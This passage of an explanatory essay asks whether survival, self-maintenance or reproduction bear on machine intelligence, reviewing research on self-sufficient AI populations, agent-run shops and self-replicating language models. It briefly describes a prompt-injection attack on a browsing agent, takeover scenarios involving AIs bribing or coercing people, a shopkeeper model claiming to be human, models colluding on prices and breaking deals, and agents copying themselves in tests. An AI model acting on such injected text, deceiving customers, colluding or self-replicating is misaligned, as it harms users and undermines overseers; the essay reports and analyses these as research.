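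The easiest task was recognising handwritten digits. A simple linear classifier was at the Limited Level, a small neural network reached the Capable Level, and a network designed for images came close to the Autonomous Level. Nearly everything else was at the Limited Level. Systems that matched images to descriptions had exponents of about 1.7 or less, below the threshold of 2, and systems that recommended products, films or music scored below 1. The language models, from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek V2 and Llama 3 families, had up to about 70 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). They approached the Capable Level in beginners' programming tasks, but not in answering factual questions or in writing, in any of nine languages.

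These grades are hard to interpret. Real tasks have a finite number of possible answers, so Zhan and colleagues treat a search as infinite when it comes close to trying them all. This makes sense for a monkey typing at random until it produces Shakespeare, but one of their tests was a multiple-choice exam with ten options. They put the models at the Limited Level on it, although someone who tried the options one by one would fail at most nine times. Their count of failures could exceed nine because it compared the right answer with every word the model could produce, not only with the ten options.

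The grade also doesn't depend on how often a system is right the first time. Suppose one student answers 999 of every 1,000 questions correctly on the first attempt but would never get the other one right, while a second student always gets the first attempt wrong and the second right. The second student has a mean of one failure and a variance of zero, which is the Autonomous Level. The first has an infinite mean and is at the Limited Level. Zhan and colleagues want to emphasise hard cases, because nobody should trust a self-driving car that is usually right but can't correct its mistakes. That is a good reason to measure reliability this way, but most people would still say that the first student knows more.

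The language models did worse at primary-school sums than at competition mathematics, a result odd enough to cast doubt on the method. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models can hardly add and subtract. A more likely explanation is that the models had to answer the sums with just a number, apparently without any written working, while in the competition problems they were given the human solution up to the word they had to predict. Predicting the next word of someone else's proof is easier than doing mental arithmetic, for people as well.

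### The projection of February 2025

Zhan and colleagues also estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach the Autonomous Level. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that the exponent rose with size in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and extended the line. The line reached the threshold at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, 10²¹ for answering factual questions and writing academic papers, and 10²⁶ for general text from the internet. They calculated that the graphics processors needed just to hold the largest of these models would cost 40 million times the market value of Apple. If affordable model size doubled every 18 months from a starting point of a trillion parameters, reaching the three sizes would take about 30, 40 and 70 years.

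The largest model tested was about 150 times the size of the smallest, and the longest projection extends the line to models more than 10¹⁵ times larger still. Zhan and colleagues consider the projection optimistic because the larger models already fell below the line on several tasks.

Later progress suggests that the Survival Game paper was pessimistic about what matters in practice. On the paper's own assumption about hardware, the largest models of late 2026 would have around two trillion parameters, about 500,000 times fewer than its target for mathematics and coding. Yet leading models have reached the gold-medal standard at mathematical olympiads, and language-model agents write and test software for hours at a time. These results don't establish the models' grade in the Survival Game, since a model can win a medal and still be hopeless at the problems it fails. But they are hard to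 reconcile with the claim that such systems do little better than trying every possibility.

The projection varied only the size of the models, but much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhan and colleagues had noticed that reinforcement learning was starting to succeed in mathematics and coding, and they said their forecast assumed no breakthrough in AI technology.

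They argue that the grades are low because a small change to a question can require a completely different answer. The equation $x^n + y^n = z^n$, for example, has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 2 and none when $n$ is 3. A system that has memorised answers to similar questions will therefore go badly wrong unless it understands why those answers are right. If this is correct, the models need to understand the task better, and the explanation doesn't imply that putting their existence at risk would give them that understanding.

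In the Survival Game, "survival" means finishing a search, not staying in existence. No part of a language model is lost when it ranks the wrong word first. Even in the story about the queue, where a wrong answer kills the individual, the count would be the same if the individual were merely sent home. The network that nearly reached the Autonomous Level at reading digits can do nothing to keep itself running, while a bacterium, which does this very well, could not attempt any of these tasks. To find out whether the need to survive makes a system more intelligent, researchers have to build one that its own mistakes can damage.

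### Learners with something to lose

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines with something like homeostasis, the process that keeps an organism's temperature, blood sugar and other internal states within the range it needs to survive. They thought this could give a machine something resembling feelings, which would motivate its behaviour and help it evaluate its actions. They also thought it might help the machine cope with changes in its surroundings.

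Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested the second idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and made its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example, depend on the digits it saw. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. A network with a very low rate hardly learns, and one with a very high rate keeps overwriting what it has learned, so too many digits from either group could ruin the network.

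The network could reject a digit's effect on its learning rate. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program used the network's guess at the current digit to calculate a new rate. It then trained one simulated copy of the network on recent images at the new rate and another at the old rate. The real network adopted the new rate only if the copy using it recognised those images better. Man and colleagues compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs to drink one of them now and then to stay alert.

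They then made the world unstable by swapping the labels of two digits at random. After one swap, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a "nine" and every image of a 9 as a "zero", which also reversed the effects of the two digits on the learning rate. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate wandered at random, and ran each version 20 times.

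When the labels never changed, the network with the constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was slightly less accurate at up to about ten swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also had the best average accuracy when periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, though it tended to keep its learning rate too high after the frequent swaps ended. Man and colleagues found the same pattern with small pictures of clothing.

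The homeostatic network clearly adapted better to rapid change, but the experiment doesn't show that vulnerability was the reason. When labels change constantly, a network needs a high learning rate to keep up. The homeostatic network found one by repeatedly testing a new rate against the old one and keeping the better. Another network could do the same with nothing at stake, by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate every 100 images. It would probably adapt at least as well, since it wouldn't have to wait for a digit that pushed the rate in the right direction. Neither of the networks that Man and colleagues used for comparison did this, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare their design with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically.

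The network may not have been vulnerable to its mistakes in the way the paper describes, either. In the published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network guessed, whatever the digit really was. Someone who mistakes beer for coffee, by contrast, still gets drunk. If the network mistakes a 3 for a 7, the program tests a higher learning rate and adopts it if it works better, so the mistake changes which option the program tests but does no direct damage.

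The idea behind the design is better than this test of it. Man and colleagues wanted to put the network's learning process at risk, so that bad judgement would lead to worse judgement. This is closer to the position of an animal too weak from hunger to hunt than a rule that just deletes the network for bad answers. Comparing a version in which the true digit affected the network with a self-tuning network that was not at risk would show whether the risk itself helps.

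### Learning from mistakes without dying of them

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, extend the proposal from a learning rate to a whole agent. They argue that current AI systems cope poorly with unfamiliar situations because they lack two features of life. An animal is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its senses, limbs and brain. It can also die, whereas a program that learns by playing a game starts again after it loses.

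They argue that an agent with these two features needs to keep its options open. They express this using empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the variety of states it might reach. A dead agent has no empowerment because it can no longer affect anything. To preserve its options over a long period, an agent has to understand what causes what, and this knowledge carries over to new situations better than a habit that works in only one. They outline how to study this with reinforcement learning.

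An agent that understands causes will plausibly cope better with new situations, but mortality is only weakly linked to that understanding. Many organisms survive by doing as little as possible. Some bacteria respond to starvation by turning into spores, which can survive for many years with almost no metabolism and almost no empowerment, since they can't influence anything around them. A designer who wants an agent to keep its options open can also reward it directly for doing so, without making it mortal.

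Mortality also hinders learning. An agent that dies the first time it walks off a cliff can't learn from the fall. Animals avoid cliffs partly because many earlier animals fell off them and left no descendants, and Bruiger points out that evolving robots the same way would mean destroying generations of robot bodies. A program that can be restarted can fall off a simulated cliff a thousand times and learn something each time.

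*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes the related but more defensible claim that agency is a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. It cites game-playing, driving and programming as areas where systems have learned through action. It also describes the advantages of agency for learning and problem-solving as a key driver of intelligence in nature. But people kept the artificial systems running. A program that learns chess by playing itself needs its moves to have consequences, but winning or losing the game is enough.

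Mortality may even limit cognitive power. Ordinary computers are "immortal" in the sense that their software can outlive any particular machine, because people can copy it to another. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that sophisticated agency requires mortal computers, but accepts that immortal ones can increase their cognitive power far more easily, since they can share knowledge with little effort and no loss. When a person dies, most of what they knew is lost, and their children have to learn even basics like the alphabet from scratch.

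### Competence against opponents

Another argument for a link between survival and intelligence is based on competition. A system that faces opponents can't rely for long on what it has already learned, because its opponents learn too. A bluff in poker, for example, stops working once the other players recognise it. Predators and prey are in a similar position, as are rival traders in a financial market.

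To stay competent in a hostile environment, a system has to keep changing, and it has to decide what to think about. Thinking takes time and energy, and a perfect calculation of a ship's position is useless once the ship has hit the rocks. Defenders of the argument say that only a self that spends the time and energy and gets the benefits can weigh one against the other. They add that a system that constantly revises itself needs something stable to organise the revisions, or it will lose its coherence. They conclude that lasting competence in a hostile environment requires a system to actively maintain a self that is distinct from that environment. This is a practical claim, so its defenders needn't hold that self-maintenance is part of what intelligence is.

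Language-model agents provide some support for the idea that having to survive makes a system more intelligent. An agent reading web pages to plan a holiday may find one containing instructions to ignore its user and send the user's passwords to a stranger. If the agent can't distinguish its user's instructions from text that somebody else planted, it is easy to hijack. A competent agent therefore needs some boundary between its own aims and the material it reads. But this boundary protects the agent's task rather than its survival, since an agent could resist every attempt to hijack it and still shut down as soon as its user asked.

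A system doesn't need a self with an interest in surviving to manage limited resources either. A chess program with ten minutes on its clock has to decide how long to spend on each move. Programmers have written rules for this, such as spending longer when the program's choice of best move keeps changing. These rules work even though the program gains nothing by winning.

The claim that competence has to last is harder to answer, because a system that is never updated does get worse at its task as conditions change. A spam filter that nobody updates will soon miss most spam, since senders change their wording to get past it. But an engineer can keep collecting new examples and retraining the filter, and filters have stayed useful this way for years against determined opponents. Bruiger makes the same point about tools in general, despite his definition of intelligence. He thinks people can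 make a tool such as a self-driving car as reliable as they need by continually refining it, and that turning it into an agent with a will of its own might make it less reliable.

A defender could reply that the lasting competence belongs to the filter and its engineers together, and that this larger system does maintain itself. That seems right as a description of what lasts, but it doesn't show that the filter would recognise spam better if it did its own upkeep. If the company replaced the engineers with a second program that retrained the filter every night, the filter would be no cleverer. Merging the two programs, so that the filter maintained itself, wouldn't make it any better at reading email either.

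Competition can also improve systems that make no effort to survive. A trading firm might run 100 programs and each month switch off the ten that lost the most money, replacing them with altered copies of the best. After a few years, selection will probably have made the programs much better at trading than the originals. None of them needs any information about being switched off, or has to do anything to prevent it. The pressure to survive acts on the collection of programs, and the firm does all the maintenance.

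More danger does not always produce more intelligence, either. Arms races between predators and prey may have favoured cleverness in some animals, but Bruiger reports that only species under low predation pressure have been able to evolve larger brains. Large brains take a long time to grow and use a lot of energy, so they are unlikely to benefit an animal that predators will probably eat within a year. Looking after oneself also takes time and effort. Most scientists do better work because other people grow their food and guard their streets, and a machine that other people maintain can likewise use its resources for its task.

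Self-maintenance is most useful when help is far away. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention disaster response and space missions, where a machine may have to deal with damage before anyone can intervene. The Cassini spacecraft orbited Saturn for 13 years. Its radio signals took more than an hour to reach Earth, so its software had to detect faults and put the spacecraft into a safe state without waiting for instructions. In 2017, when it had almost run out of fuel, its controllers steered it into Saturn's atmosphere. It sent back measurements for as long as its thrusters could keep its antenna pointed at Earth.

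## The test of carrying on without humans

According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, which published the text of his post, Vitalik Buterin defines an AI as AGI if, given robot bodies, it could continue civilization by itself after all humans suddenly disappeared. Cassini could handle a fault while it waited for instructions, but Buterin's definition requires something closer to building another Cassini, which the spacecraft could not do.

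Buterin admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but he thought it captured what many people feel separates AGI from the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly needs human input. He sees superintelligence as a further step, which begins when a person working with the machine no longer adds anything, as has happened in chess. Both prospects frighten him, and he would rather people built tools that extend human thought.

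Under the definition, the AI already has robots, and the only test is whether it would know what to do with them. The definition is less clear about what the robots would have to achieve. Machines that mined ore, ran power stations and built more machines for a thousand years would have survived, but many people would hesitate to call the result a civilization.

### Cotra's milestone

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made a similar idea more precise in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Her milestone is a self-sufficient population of AI systems, together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that keep the industry running. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human died, or at least until they reached physical limits.

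To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace whatever wore out, including the data centres and power stations. To grow, they could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient or distilling themselves into smaller models. Once they could fit no more, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build new data centres and power stations.

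The machines would also have to invent things. Over a long enough period, sources of raw materials run short, their own industry may heat or pollute their surroundings, and a geomagnetic storm could threaten the power supply. Cotra thinks coping with all this would eventually take science far beyond what humans know. She imagines the hardware might become microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon.

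Unlike Buterin's definition, the milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose that in 2032 AI systems could maintain every power station by operating robots, but the electricity companies still used human crews and had bought no robots. If everyone died that year, the AIs would have the skill to repair a turbine but no robots to do it with. Cotra allows that they might find a way round this. She regards the dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies in the AI industry to automate their own production within a couple of years of its becoming possible. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future, which the milestone exposes.

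She thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years of her post, and more likely than not will within ten. By this forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries.

Cotra offers this criterion as a replacement for the term AGI, which she tries to avoid, and not as an account of what intelligence is. She denies that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when she wrote, met OpenAI's definition of AGI, but she won't argue the point for long, since people have plainly built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent". It bothers her more that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" mean very different things to different readers. Two people can agree that AGI has arrived while only one of them believes that machines could outlive humanity by 2036. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already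 here would find her forecast crazy, and she wants a milestone that would make that disagreement explicit.

Cotra's other reason is that she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed every human before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. This reasoning applies only to systems that need to survive their own actions. A program that steered a large asteroid into the Earth could kill everyone without being able to keep the power on. Cotra also accepts that AIs might control the world while still relying on people for physical work, so the danger could come well before the milestone.

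### From a dead processor to a new one

Suppose a processor in a data centre burns out the morning after the plague. Replacing it takes a long series of tasks, and people still do most of the physical ones today.

| Step | Who or what does it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice the fault and move the work to another processor | Ordinary data-centre software |
| Write and correct the programs involved | Language-model agents do much of it, while people choose tasks and check results |
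| Remove the dead processor and fit a spare | Human technicians |
| Keep the electricity on | Automatic controls, with people to maintain and repair the plant |
| Design the next generation of chips | Engineers, with AI-assisted tools |
| Mine and purify the quartz | People operating machines |
| Make wafers and etch the circuits | Machines for most routine steps, with specialists to adjust and repair them |
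| Deliver the new chip | Mostly people, with driverless vehicles in some places |
| Build and repair robots that could replace all these people | People and factory robots |

The evidence is strongest for the software. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its writer delegates more programming to models than he would expect a junior engineer to handle, though he still has to correct their mistakes. Starting another copy of a model is also a software task, and agents have done it in tests.

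The physical steps are harder to assess, because nobody seems to have mapped them in detail. Cotra discussed them with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, in the Asterisk magazine debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants somebody to work out the real number and track it as it falls, because it matters a great deal whether AIs need a million people or only a few hundred whom they could bribe or coerce.

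Manufacturers already produce humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra and Lee agree that these robots can't yet substitute for people. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI could suddenly make the existing bodies useful. Lee is more concerned with the bodies. Picking up an object without crushing it takes a sense of touch that robots mostly lack. Robots also wear out, and one whose elbow motor fails every week is far less useful than a human body, which works for decades and heals when it's cut.

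Lee's favourite comparison is with Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch along the pavement. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier and needed no great technical breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent. Cotra answers that very intelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and design small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

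Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a driverless lorry. This would make good business sense but leave the AIs far from self-sufficient. In a supply chain with 500 steps, for example, each step might have a 99 per cent chance of running for a month without human help. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain would do so is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

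### Paying for its own computing

A much less demanding test leaves human industry in place and requires only that an AI support itself financially. A commenter on *AGI is Here* suggested several thresholds as more useful than AGI. In one, a model copies its own weights to another server and earns enough, honestly or by fraud, to pay for the computing it uses. It would then be like most adults, who don't produce their own food or electricity but can pay the people who do. The commenter thought models were not close, because they could do only about 12 hours' worth of human work before needing help and could not properly learn on the job.

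Some people in the cryptocurrency world want AI agents that have their own wallets and persist without any particular operator, but Buterin does not. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he worries about the growing "feedback distance" between humans and AIs.

The nearest evidence comes from trials in which a model runs a small business. Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something useful that Claude Opus 4.5 could not do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been trying this with the start-up Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom that began as little more than a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad. The first version of the shopkeeper lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human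 wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but the sums were still small. One message sent during the trial reported revenue of 2,649 dollars towards a quarterly target of 15,000. People stocked the shelves, approved the purchases and stepped in when the shopkeeper made mistakes. For example, it was ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

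Less friendly customers did more damage in a trial at the Wall Street Journal. Futurism reported that two agents, which started with a balance of 1,000 dollars, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up broke.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model manages an imaginary vending machine for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI tracks the results on its page *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned 500 dollars into just over 8,000, about an eighth of the 63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make.

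Later models competed with one another on a simulated San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which can't be compared directly with the $63,000 because rivals drive prices down.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a brief online summary, adds that the simulation charges models $100 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they write. If so, a model that ends the year richer has paid for its own computing, at least in simulated money.

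Running a physical shop has been harder. Andon Labs leased one in San Francisco for 7,500 dollars a month and gave an agent called Luna 100,000 dollars, a credit card and two human employees to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September the balance had fallen to 60,000 dollars, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The true loss may be larger than this 40,000-dollar fall. Five months' rent alone comes to 37,500 dollars, which would leave only 2,500 for wages, stock and tokens, so either the shop sold a good deal or Andon Labs paid some of the bills separately.

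A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona has done no better. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. One explanation, from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14 (2026) in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, is that Mona stopped ordering pastries because unsold ones were going to waste, so customers who wanted something to eat walked out.

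Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, is more optimistic about the original vending machine. In June 2026 he said he didn't think humans could do much better with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but his company's estimate suggests that humans could do several times better in the simulation. Both may be right, since an office fridge has a limited number of customers. Petersson accepts that the agents do best in simple businesses and get overwhelmed when a hundred requests arrive at once.

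These losses show that present agents are poor at running shops, but covering costs is a bad measure of intelligence. If the price of tokens fell by 90%, Mona might pay for its own computing without becoming any cleverer. A simple program that mines bitcoin understands nothing, yet it can earn more than its electricity costs when the price of bitcoin is high. Most ten-year-olds earn nothing, even though they are intelligent.

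### Populations and individuals

The test of carrying on without humans can't apply to individuals, because no single human could pass it. People who depend on others are still intelligent, so a fair test has to compare a population of AIs with a population of humans.

Humans might also struggle with part of this test. Lee asked what would happen if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all their machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which setting prevents which fault in a particular machine. Billions of intelligent people would spend those decades unable to do something the AIs would have to do. If AIs failed at it too, the reason might be the same lack of experience. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge before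 the AIs would have to manage without humans, because it would be profitable.

Humans would survive the loss because they don't need chips. Their bodies grow from ordinary food and repair themselves. If human babies could be made only in a factory as complicated as a chip plant, humans would have died out before anyone learned to smelt iron, although people then were presumably as intelligent as people are now. A population that runs on chips would find it much harder to survive, so its failure would not show that it was less intelligent than a human population.

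Failing the test might not reflect a shortcoming in the AIs. Two countries could have identical AI systems, with 50 million good robots installed in one and robots banned in the other to protect jobs. If everyone in both countries died, the AIs might carry on in the first and stop within weeks in the second, only because of the robots. Cotra's milestone counts that difference, which makes sense for forecasting but would be a mistake in a definition of intelligence.

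Cotra and Lee discuss a weaker milestone that would help distinguish between the two explanations. In this scenario, a group of humans wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way at least ten years before robots could take over the physical work, though he hopes nobody would accept it.

The Stockholm café is a small version of this arrangement, since Mona has human baristas to act for it. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Robots would not have prevented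 these mistakes. Present agents lack some of the practical judgement that the test requires, even when people do the physical work for them.

A large population of AIs would not necessarily correct such mistakes. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper agent a chief executive, a second agent meant to impose some discipline. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. An agent with a separate job, designing custom clothing, was more useful. A million copies of one model might all make the same mistake, whereas human populations get much of their resilience from people who know different things and notice each other's errors.

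This is a reason to doubt that present language models could continue civilization, even with perfect robots. It is also the kind of objection that critics of Chen and his colleagues already make, that the models reason badly about some practical matters. Asking a model to plan a menu could expose the same weakness. The disappearance of humanity makes the consequences worse, but it doesn't reveal a separate component of intelligence.

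Success would be more informative than failure. If a population of AIs kept mines, chip factories and power stations running for a century and solved new problems as they arose, its range of abilities would be hard to explain without general intelligence. The evidence would come from the difficulty of the work, not from survival itself.

### Centuries and then collapse

Some writers on AI risk would not accept even a few centuries as enough. They hold that there is a correct method of general intelligence, which humans use, and that other systems may only approximate it. An approximation can be excellent within some range and useless outside it. For example, $x - x^3/6$ approximates $\sin x$ well when $x$ is small. At $x = 0.5$, both round to 0.479. At $x = 5$, the sine is about −0.96, while the approximation gives −15.83.

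An AI civilization might plan well enough to outlast humanity and prosper for a thousand years, then gradually become confused over the next hundred thousand and finally stop. On this view, it would never have been generally intelligent, however much it had achieved. Other signs that a system only approximates general intelligence would be that it is brilliant in some subjects but incompetent in others, and that it can't open up new fields without help from a real general intelligence.

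The second group of signs is more useful, because researchers can look for them now. Mona's eggs and the same models' skill at programming are a fair example of uneven ability. Eventual collapse is much weaker evidence. A civilization might collapse because it ran out of a material or a comet hit it, and even a competent one might make one bad choice. No one knows whether humans would pass, either. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and has had industry for fewer than 300, so its ability to run an industrial civilization for even a thousand years is untested.

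The comparison with a formula also ignores the ability to correct mistakes. The formula gives the same wrong answer at $x = 5$ every time, but a mathematician who makes a mistake can check the proof and correct the error. A population of AIs that could notice its own drift might do the same, or might design a better successor before the drift became serious. This depends on how well the population detects its own mistakes, which can be tested without running it for a thousand years.

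## Language models that copy or breed themselves

A population of AIs that outlived humanity would eventually have to build its own chips, but copying a language model takes far less if there are already computers to run it on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested several ways a language model could reproduce, some of them closer to breeding than to copying a file. He wanted to know whether such a model could be alive, not whether it was intelligent. But his smallest models can do almost nothing except reproduce, so they are a good test of how much reproduction has to do with intelligence.

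### Which definition of life to test

Scientists and philosophers have never agreed on a definition of life. Hintze sorts the proposed definitions into five groups and considers how well language models fit each.

| Family | What makes something alive | Hintze's view of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | It maintains its order by consuming free energy from its environment | Not so different from organisms, since training turns electricity into an ordered model |
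| Chemoton | It combines a metabolism, a membrane and a template that carries information | They carry information but have no metabolism or membrane |
| Autopoietic | It produces its own components and boundary | They come close, since they write code and data for training other models, but they don't make their boundary |
| Darwinian | It is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution | Only experiments can settle it |
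| Holistic | It has enough of a cluster of properties, or has them to some degree | No sharp test is possible |

He chose the fourth definition, the Darwinian one. The first three, and the word "chemical" in the fourth, reflect life as it exists on Earth, but artificial life researchers have long studied other forms it could take. Without that word, the Darwinian definition requires that a system reproduces, that its offspring inherit its variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The system also has to do the reproducing itself. Transport planners often improve bus timetables by a kind of artificial selection, but a timetable isn't alive, because a separate program copies and alters it.

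A definition can be easy to test and still be wrong. A defender of autopoiesis would also dispute the third row of the table, because a model that writes training data for its successor is helping to make a different model, while a cell that repairs its membrane is maintaining itself.

### A description used twice

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't recite them to make a copy. Hintze took his solution from von Neumann, who realised that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself and has to use it twice. The machine first follows the description as instructions for building its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. Without that copy, the offspring couldn't reproduce. The description can't include a description of itself, because that one would have to include another, and so on without end. Cells solve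 the problem in the same way, by reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

In Hintze's experiment, the description is a computer program of 1,791 characters, which he calls the genome. A model produces it when prompted with the words "Let there be life!" A sealed environment, "the box", then uses the text both as a program and as training data. It runs the program, which builds a new network and trains it on the text, so the network learns to produce the same text. The box then prompts the new network, and the cycle starts again.

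The mutations come from the way language models write. The box picks each character at random according to the network's probabilities, so if the network gives wrong characters even a small probability, the box will sometimes pick one.

Hintze followed one line of these models, each with about 1.2 million parameters, for three generations. Of the 20 offspring he took from each model, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If errors are independent and each character is wrong with probability $e$, the chance of an exact copy is $(1-e)^{1791}$. Setting this to 0.7, about the observed fraction, gives an error in roughly one character out of 5,000.

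All 17 inexact copies had fatal errors, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. One of them saved the trained network under the wrong filename, so the box couldn't find it. To see whether a harmless mutation would be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which don't affect how the program runs. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs." All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

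Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome while working as Hintze's coding agent. Hintze then asked other models to write one and gave them up to five attempts to correct their mistakes. Five of nine flagship models produced a genome whose offspring could also reproduce, as did two of seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models he ran locally, which had up to 30 billion parameters, succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 counts as one of the flagship failures because its provider's content filter blocked the direct request, and another flagship model was unavailable. The larger models had only one conversation each, so the exact counts aren't very informative, but writing a replicator clearly takes a fairly capable model.

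The flagship models did not reproduce in this experiment. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a working genome, the systems that replicated were tiny networks that could recite the genome but could not have written it.

### What selection improves

The first genome already copied itself too well to improve much, so Hintze made a worse one. Its network had about 27,000 parameters and learned so slowly that only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. He also added 48 lines that set features such as the network's size and its learning rate, so that a mutation could change how well the network learned without breaking the program.

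A population of 100 such networks then competed. Each network received the same amount of computing, paid for its own training out of it, and spent the rest on offspring. The number of offspring was therefore

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B - C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

where $B$ is the computing each network receives, $C$ is the cost of training it, $R$ is the cost of one offspring, and the brackets mean rounding down. Hintze set $B$ to 40 trillion arithmetic operations and $R$ to one trillion. Training the ancestor cost 15.6 trillion, so it had 24 offspring, of which one or two would be exact copies. The box drew the next generation of 100 at random from all the offspring.

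The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 networks working in each of the first three generations after the ancestor. But by generation 16 the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5 to 92 per cent, mainly because of two mutations. Each had deleted a line break, which merged two settings into nonsense that the program skipped. The first mutation made the network slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working networks in the last generation had inherited both.

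In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant used very few because it barely trained its network. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, but its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also had the genome of one line of models carry an abridged story by Ambrose Bierce alongside the means of reproduction, and selected the line for copying accurately with few resources. The resources needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Selection also turned the small language model into something close to a look-up table. It lost its attention layer, the part of the network that relates different parts of a text to one another. It didn't need attention because reciting one fixed text only requires a record of which character goes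 in which position.

Another line carried 100 facts, and its first model could answer a question about each of them. Selection again rewarded only copying, so forgetting facts didn't make a model less likely to reproduce. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, such as "sporo" for "sport", and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

A third line did become better at a task. Its genome included a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game, where it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player started at chance and was perfect after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. But Hintze had selected this line by its score in the game. The same kind of search without a language model improved about as fast, so the improvement came from this selection, and reproducing through a language model added little.

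### Why perfect copies don't evolve

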